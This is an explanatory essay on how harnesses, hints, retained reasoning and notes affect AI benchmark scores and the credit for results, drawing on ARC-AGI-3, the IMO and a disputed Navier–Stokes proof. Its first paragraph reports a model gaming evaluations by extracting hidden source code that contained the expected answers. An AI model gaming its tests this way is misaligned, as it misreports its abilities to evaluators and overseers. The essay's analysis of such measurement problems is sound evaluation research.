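METR believes that the prompts in a harness can also affect how often a model cheats. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a change of harness raises a score, it may have made the model better at the work or only more likely to cheat.

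How much, then, does a leaderboard of complete systems reveal about the models inside them? Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 harnesses. They estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences one wants to measure. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with an unlimited supply of similar tasks, their formula reduces to:

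reliability = M / (M + I / n)

M is the variance between models that persists across harnesses, I is the variance that arises because certain models suit certain harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. Only adding harnesses, not tasks, can shrink I / n.

Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. The lowest value was for Online Mind2Web, and adding infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.153. A buyer could trust that benchmark to compare two finished products but learn almost nothing from it about which product had the better model. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between model rankings from two harnesses on Online Mind2Web at 0.151,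 with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. They also found that the choice of harness often changes which tasks a model solves without changing its total much, so similar totals can reflect quite different abilities.

### Skill that builders can buy

These experiments measure what a harness adds but don't show where its contents came from. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the source of a skill is more informative than the skill itself. Its main historical example is chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need planning, learning and other general abilities to beat the best players, because people need them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without most of those abilities, and what its makers learned applied to little except similar board games.

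Skill at chess, like success on the exams Mitchell discussed, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a program than in a person, because an engineer may have done the thinking and written down the result. Chollet says such a program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone has written a proof.

He says developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data. To illustrate the second method, he imagines a system that stores situations from a video game in a simple table, each with a good response, and looks up the one closest to the current situation. With unlimited simulated play to fill the table, the system could reach any level of skill at that game but would be useless at a different one.

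Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met. His formula roughly divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of priors and experience. If two assistants become equally good at approving invoices, but one needed 20 corrections and the other needed 5,000 past cases and a consultant's table of rules, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

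The definition requires a stricter idea of what is new. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system hasn't met, while developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. When the consultant's pipeline correctly approves tomorrow's haulage invoice, it generalises only in the system-centric sense. It has never processed that invoice, but the consultant anticipated haulage invoices and wrote a rule for them. An invoice for customs duty, which nobody mentioned in the interviews, would test developer-aware generalisation. Chollet observes that treating the developer as part of the system turns system-centric generalisation into the developer-aware kind.

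He designed the ARC puzzles, the basis of ARC Prize's tests, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Contestants can still prepare their systems in ways that raise their scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach 24% on the second version. It also reports that large commercial models, which were free of the contest's limits on computing, had scored far higher by early 2026. A dispute about harnesses on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, again raised the question of how much such preparation contributes to a score.

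One can accept Chollet's point about credit without accepting his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. In practice, it is hard to total up the priors and experience of a model trained on a large part of the written record, and even its developers may not know whether its training included a given problem. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when one only wants the task done.

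### From translated problems to a public pipeline

Mathematics is a good place to apply these ideas because experts can check a proof whatever produced it, which leaves only the credit to argue about. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. The translators needed to understand each problem precisely but didn't need to solve it, so most of the credit for the proofs belongs to the systems, although they could not have attempted the problems without that help.

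A year later that help was no longer necessary. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and solved five of the six 2025 problems perfectly, which was enough for gold. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) then solved the same five problems using models already on the market. Their pipeline prompts a model to write a solution and improve it. The same model, given different instructions, then checks the solution strictly and lists errors and gaps for the solver to fix. The cycle repeats, and the pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times.

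An independent group, MathArena, had already tested the bare models by letting each write 32 solutions to a problem and choose its best. Grok-4 scored 21.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and GPT-5 38.1%. In the pipeline, all three solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which Huang and Yang score as 85.7%.

A better harness widened the gap between the models in the worked example, but here it closed the gap completely. With Grok-4 as the weak model and GPT-5 as the strong one, the Shapley value assigns about 56 of the 64 points gained to the pipeline and about 8 to the choice of model. The small share for the choice of model means only that all three models were good enough for the pipeline to work with. A model from 2022 would presumably have solved nothing in the same pipeline.

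Huang and Yang's conclusion that the gain isolates the contribution of their pipeline is a little too strong, because the pipeline also gives the model more computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. The second step helped partly by giving it another 32,768. Some of the credit therefore belongs to separating the examiner from the solver, and some to the extra thinking. A fair test would give the bare model the same total number of thinking tokens.

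They were more careful about their own contribution as mathematicians. In their first experiments they told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. A teacher might give either hint, but choosing a method can be a large part of solving an Olympiad problem. They later removed the hints and changed nothing else. The pipeline still solved both problems but used more computation, so in this case the hints made the solutions faster to find but weren't necessary.

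The pipeline also passed a reasonable test of developer-aware generalisation. After its code was public, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new contest for university students, which requires much more advanced knowledge. Huang and Yang could not have tailored the pipeline to those problems. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while the bare model scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. This result is still limited to contest mathematics and is no evidence that the pipeline would help with unrelated work such as processing invoices.

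### Scales for grading autonomy

Research is harder to grade than a contest because people also choose the problem, judge whether an answer is interesting and write the paper. Feng and colleagues propose grading results on two axes. The first is who did the mathematics: primarily people, people and AI together, or essentially the AI alone. The second is significance, which has five levels: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. They compare the idea to the published levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

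Rating autonomy separately from mathematical significance helps readers avoid assuming that a result is important because an AI produced it with little help. Aletheia solved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open, with little or no help, but most of them turned out to be quite elementary. One was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, so Aletheia's researchers left it out. They placed none of their own results in the top two levels of significance.

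Feng and colleagues' best case for autonomy is a paper on eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. They class the paper as both autonomous and publishable. Aletheia produced all its mathematical content, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem. Those mathematicians had defined the constants, worked out some examples and decided that a general formula was worth having. People also wrote the final text, on the principle that an author has to be accountable for it. "Without human intervention" fairly describes the search for the proof, but not the whole project. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a "human-AI interaction card" with each result, so that readers can see what people typed.

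Other scales define their levels differently. At the top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, a person brings an idea and outlines a plan, and an agent then works for hours or days. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, uses five levels. At the fourth, the AI works toward objectives set by people, and at the fifth it must also choose the objectives. The same work can therefore put an AI at the top of one scale and below the top of another. *ZGCM-1* also grades its own team's use of AI in building the model. Running experiments reached the fourth level, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at the second. The report suggests grading each task separately, which seems sensible because a single grade would have hidden this difference.

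Autonomy also depends on what the AI already knows. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that has access to all existing mathematics with an imagined "MathZero" that starts from the foundations and has to rediscover the rest. Both could work without human help, but the first can draw on the results of many generations of mathematicians. Those results are priors in Chollet's sense, and none of the scales based on human involvement accounts for them.

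### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. Whether this can happen was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below, then describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under the mathematicians' direction.

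OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). They set the new model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached the Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after the first of them started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

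Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, gave a different account of the proof's origin. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had made progress on the problem in August and already found a blow-up in the related Euler equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used their model to complete the work with a single prompt. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this, telling reporters that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. Scientific American also traces forcing, the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof, to earlier work by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

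The dispute is about what the people at OpenAI knew and what they passed on. It doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, since a computer has checked it. If Buckmaster is right, the prompt contained something like Huang and Yang's hint to use induction, but taken from a competitor's unpublished work. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the result would then look more like collaboration than autonomy, although the collaborators were outside the company and unwilling. If Bubeck is right, the agents found the route themselves, starting from published mathematics. Even then, people chose the problem, so the work would be at the fourth of the five levels in *ZGCM-1*. They also chose it after hearing that problems of this kind were starting to be solved, which would help anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars.

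How much a hint would have helped is an empirical question. Solving the Olympiad problems without the hints took only some extra computation, but a research problem may offer far more wrong methods to try. OpenAI could help settle whether people supplied the method by publishing the prompts with their dates, as an interaction card would require. That couldn't rule out that unpublished work had reached the model by another route. Axios reports a wider worry among researchers about whether it is safe to use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

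To divide the credit between the model and its 10,000-agent harness, somebody would have to give the same problem to a single agent running the internal model and to 10,000 agents running an older model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI stressed it had used a general-purpose reasoning model, with no system for searching through proof strategies, for an earlier result on an Erdős problem. Information like this is more useful to a forecaster than the number of agents because it helps indicate whether the same system could start on a different problem tomorrow.

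## What did the ARC-AGI-3 scores show about models and harnesses?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, built it to test whether an AI can handle situations that neither it nor its developers prepared for. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. People disagree about how much of that rise is due to the models, because one model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same games.

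### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern from the top left corner.

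*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the benchmark, says the games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their makers' APIs, which let other software send requests to the models. It keeps the other 55 for a competition.

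The score rewards economy. For each level the AI finishes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human figure, h:

level score = (min(1.15, h / a))²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level earns 25%. If the AI takes 100, it earns 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from outweighing everything else. (The paper also gives 115% as the most a level can earn, which fits the formula in Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, where the squaring comes before the cap. The two versions differ only when the AI beats the human figure.)

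An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. An AI that matches the human action count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five levels but takes twice the human action count on each scores 25%.

A model can therefore score near zero despite some success. ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that only just finished the first level of every five-level game would score about 0.3%. The human number comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, such as the third best of five. People who gave up don't count, so 100% doesn't correspond to an ordinary player. *momom2's shortform* complains that this baseline is noisy and that the squaring punishes below-human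 play for no reason. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

### Why ARC Prize barred harnesses

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it tested four leading models on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and Grok-4.20 lowest, at 0.10%. Every model got the same short prompt, which told it to win the game and said that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize gave the models no tools and excluded harnesses from its official leaderboard.

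ARC Prize put harness builders' self-reported scores on a separate community leaderboard because it wanted to measure the models and not the human intelligence that had gone into a system. Anyone who has seen the public games can build the answers into a harness. To prove this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. A builder who hasn't seen a particular game can still add advice about games of this kind or choose tools that suit them, which raises the score without making the model better at anything else. ARC Prize wanted the AI to be in the same position as a person who walks into the test centre with no briefing and no aids, so that the test would measure what Chollet's 2019 framework calls developer-aware generalisation.

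The main evidence came from an experiment in which hired researchers built harnesses around three public games. The harnesses were then tested on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A long game soon fills the context window with grids, so a harness from a group at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its past moves for what it needed. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

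ARC Prize concluded from TR87 that the models could read the grids well enough, since the harness used the same text format. It also concluded that performance with engineered harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. That seems too strong, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had built the harness for. The harness apparently carried over to one new game but not to another.

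Later results from the competition also count against the claim. Entries run offline on a single graphics processor and play games their builders have never seen. The leading entry in June, from a team called Tufa Labs, was a small open model that played by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize compared to the Duke harness. According to Banwait, it scored 1.21%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won the competition in December with 72.56%. Systems built for these games can evidently do well on new games of the same kind. The scores don't show whether those systems would be useful elsewhere, which was ARC Prize's larger concern.

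Barring harnesses doesn't keep out all task-specific work either, because developers can train a model on many similar games. ARC Prize regards this as overfitting too, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model. It suspects that something similar happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier ARC puzzles. While reasoning about one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in the grid to the right colours, although the prompt hadn't given the colour code. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, about four times the previous record, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic didn't explain the gain, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* named targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

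### Two settings in OpenAI's API

In May, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays of games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and attributed the failures to the models. The models often noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it. They mistook games for Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they beat a level by luck and took a wrong theory into the next one. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, but it kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

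That analysis led OpenAI to examine its own model's attempts, and it found another cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that after every action, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, the text the model writes for itself before replying. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

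OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other compacts the history instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result. It also published a score only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But neither setting added any information about the games. Even with both on, Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score on the same games OpenAI estimated at 48%.

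Sol's 38.3% on the public games is about three times its official score of 13.3% on the same games, a figure that Zeng, Wang and colleagues also report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. People often compare the 38.3% instead with Sol's official 7.8% on the semi-private games, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* did this, and its headline comparison of 38.3% for Sol with 30.2% for Opus 5 also mixes the two sets. There is no simple way to convert scores between the sets. The March paper called the public games easier than the private ones, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private set.

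Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. In remarks The Decoder added to its article, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose API settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use. Models from different companies would then play under different settings. He called this a potential parity issue but thought it acceptable if the settings and cost were clear to readers.

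Chollet's rule depends on what a harness was built for, which isn't always a good guide to how general it is. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, where the same weights had earned 13.3% and 38.3%. The new score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The rule excludes Schema because it was built for ARC-AGI-3, yet forming a theory and testing it is about as general as a method can be. The rule might allow the toolkit in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, since developers also use that toolkit for ordinary software.

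### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September ARC Prize added a distinction close to Chollet's to its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs of one model in two harnesses, all on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is minimal and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

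| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

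The amount of reasoning affected scores greatly in the Standard harness but very little in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores are probably noise. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every reasoning level. On games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

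Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model at low effort does some of its reasoning in private, and that part is lost. The bottom row also counts against the idea that retained reasoning explains the whole gap. If Astra really did no private reasoning in that run, there was nothing to retain, and the 61-point gain must have come from how the Provider Adapter handled the rest of the history.

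OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and news outlets compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. It points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in the eight weeks or so between the two models. TNW then makes a similar mistake when it says that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% is a semi-private score, while Banwait lists Nvidia's result as self-reported and on the public games.

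Astra also needed little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally used about as many actions as a human. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could win. The people had about 20 minutes for a game, while Astra had no limit on its thinking time between moves.

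Astra's notes in the Standard harness were unusually dense. For one game it invented a shorthand that recorded the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts, followed by an ordered list of changes to make. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. PRO-LONG came from an outside team that had helped ARC Prize test the games before launch. For a maze with guards, Astra started with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols, along with a script that compared its predictions with what it saw. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Astra still deserves much of the credit for the tools, because PRO-LONG supplied a place to run programs but the model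 worked out what each game needed. In the invoice pipeline, the consultant did that part.

Newer models have since raised both scores. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness in November and 100% with the Provider Adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.72% as Fable's best score, presumably from a Provider Adapter run. Fable therefore leads in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter by a margin too small for a single run to establish reliably.

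### Did the minimal harness expose a weakness or create one?

ARC Prize wants people and machines to take the same test, but the official harness removed Sol's earlier reasoning after every move, while the people in the test centre remembered what they had been thinking. OpenAI had trained Sol to rely on that reasoning. Some of the failures that ARC Prize described in May, such as beating a level without learning from it, are what one would expect from a player that keeps losing its earlier reasoning, and to that extent the harness created the weakness. It was also misleading to call the March setup a test with no harness, since somebody had to decide what the model would remember and when to delete it.

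However, the models could have worked around the problem by writing their plans in their replies, since the prompt specified that the whole reply would carry over. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite this more explicitly, announcing the change in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, when that model had reached just 1.5%. Astra and Fable 5.2 did far better under much the same restrictions. The Standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes for a successor that remembers nothing else. An office assistant would need that skill, but it isn't the same as the skill of exploring an unfamiliar game.

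Lost memory also explains only part of Sol's low score. Sol scored 87 points below full marks on the public games, and OpenAI's two settings recovered 25 of those points. Schema recovered most of the rest without changing the weights, so Sol could write and test theories of these games but didn't do so reliably unless a harness required it to. In PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own programs to do this. The improvement from Sol to Astra may therefore be less in raw ability than in how well the model uses it, but PRO-LONG and Schema differ too much for this to be more than a guess.

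Banwait instead attributes the models' trouble to perception rather than planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several formats. When it received the grid as rows of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also run code, it needed 6. He tried each format only once, so the exact counts mean little, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Still, perception seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle for every model, because Sol's score tripled while it was still reading the grids as text, and Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness in the original format.

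### Is retained reasoning part of the model?

TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But a buyer can assemble the same system, because the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can switch on. TNW's headline also goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model, because Sol reached only 38.3% with very similar settings, although on a different set of games. Dividing the credit properly by the Shapley method would require Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's results don't include that score and list only 7.78% for Sol.

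Retained reasoning is close to a native capability because, like other written reasoning, it needs no human work for the particular task, even though it is stored outside the weights. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use. For comparing models from different companies, there is some reason to prefer the Standard score, since the same limits apply to every model.

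Neither score is much evidence of how far the ability extends. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI, noting that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra a genuine advance and said the key question was how robust its models of unfamiliar situations would be in open-ended work.

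The scores also don't show progress on continual learning across games. Astra clearly carries lessons from one level to the next, which is what ARC Prize meant by the term in May. But its notes and retained reasoning last for only one game, and its weights don't change, so it starts its fifty-fifth game with no more experience than it had when it started its first.

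## How could notes, retrieval and long context replace learning in the weights?

A harness could have saved GPT-6 Astra's notes from one ARC-AGI-3 game and loaded them for the next. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that passing notes on like this can provide most of the practical benefits of continual learning, even if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights after release.

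### Memories and documentation

In the post's account, a model works on a task and takes in perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information, all of which fits in its context window. When it finishes, it writes two kinds of text. Memories are short notes, such as "the company prefers to communicate in German", that every later session starts with in its context window. Documentation is a much longer account of what the model did and learned, which stays on disk for later sessions to open when they need it.

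The invoice assistant's rule about haulage bills under £400 should be a memory, because nothing would otherwise prompt the assistant to search for it. The history of a dispute with one supplier can go in the documentation, with a line in the memories giving its location. This deals with the main weakness of plain retrieval, which is that the assistant may not search for information it needs.

Developers already do a version of this, but the post concedes that it doesn't work very well yet. It says this is because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out which of its knowledge came from this job and which was already in its weights, then guess how a fresh session will interpret the note. Reading notes takes skill too. In the post's test, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up.

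### How long the window would last

Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it fills up in 500 days.

The post's numbers are invented to show how much room there is. The higher rate seems generous, since few people memorise thousands of words of new information every day and keep them for life. A note of the haulage rule takes about 30 tokens, so half a million tokens would hold more than 16,000 such rules, more than any accounts office is likely to have.

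A new model inherits the old one's memories and documentation and starts by compressing them. A better model might write more densely, delete things it already learned in training, or move memories into the documentation because it is better at looking things up when needed. The post's guess is that this compression and a longer context window might add another 50 days, and that the same could happen with each release.

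Whether this can go on indefinitely depends on how fast memories accumulate and how fast new models trim them. Suppose a new model arrives every 50 days and halves the memories it inherits. At 10,000 tokens a day, halving a full store frees space for only 25 days. The memories would eventually peak at a million tokens before each release, so the window would have to grow to 1.5 million. At 1,000 tokens a day, each new model would have to trim the memories by just 10% to keep them within half of today's window indefinitely.

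Repeatedly compressing notes loses detail. If each round halves every note, four rounds leave the earliest ones at a sixteenth of their original length. Some of the lost text will be repetition, but some may be the detail that made a note useful. The documentation can preserve that detail, but this helps only if the model still looks there.

The post goes further and says that if new models came out every day or every hour, the process would be functionally identical to continual learning. That seems too strong, because the post itself separates having the right information from being more capable, and says that gains in capability will come only from new models. Those gains come from the developer's general training, not from the months one copy spent processing a particular firm's invoices.

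### Training a model to take notes

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, scoring each attempt at a task. The post suggests delaying the score until the model has finished a task and written notes, and a fresh copy has used those notes on another task. The reward would depend on how well both did, minus a penalty for long notes. As a rough guess, 89% of the follow-up tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

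Longer chains of sessions would also reward a model for correcting old notes, which matters because stale notes can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. However, the plan's length penalty might push models towards a shorthand that people can't read.

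The post didn't test any of this. The closest test is *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) by Engram, a company that works on AI memory. Engram had Claude models write notes on three workspaces, including a synthetic law firm with about 100 million tokens of files. It then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models to answer questions using the notes. The trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models given the same notes without training. The benefit persisted after 23 million tokens of later edits to the notes, so the models had apparently learned how to use notes in general, not just what these notes contained.

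This is encouraging for the half of the plan that involves reading notes. The trained models never wrote any, which the post describes as especially hard. Engram also used a LoRA adapter to train the skill of using notes into the weights, so its system is a hybrid that keeps the facts in notes.

### Must a model learn the way people do?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that a person is born with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts as random numbers. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, therefore falls between evolution and human learning. That may be why it takes trillions of words, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. In-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Amodei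 called it a little weaker and more short-term than learning on the job, but he thought a million tokens could amount to days of human learning.

He concluded that training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure and said there might be gaps. He also thought there was a good chance somebody would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway.

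Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not one of the top complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory. His own video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model could study the earlier interviews, the edit history and the online comments, and could question Patel and his staff. That would work to the extent that the records reveal the editors' judgement, but an edit history often doesn't show why an editor made a cut.

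Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, rejects the idea that AI has to learn as Patel's editors do. He argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his 2025 reply to Patel, that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for AI's current path. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI. *do we need models to be continuous learners?* quotes his comparison with aviation, in which developers have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737 as fast as possible. Transformer also quotes his prediction that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn.

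Lambert is right that a machine doesn't have to copy the human method, so the fact that a model relies on notes is no reason in itself to doubt it. But the comparison with a 737 doesn't settle whether the model works well enough. Everyone can see that a 737 flies, whereas people still disagree about whether a model with good notes does what an experienced employee does.

### Very long context

Longer context windows reduce how much information is lost, because less of it has to be compressed. Amodei sees lengthening them as an engineering problem. The computer running a model has to keep a key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results for every token in the window, which takes up a lot of expensive memory. He attributes some of the drop in quality that people notice with long inputs to companies training models on shorter contexts than they serve.

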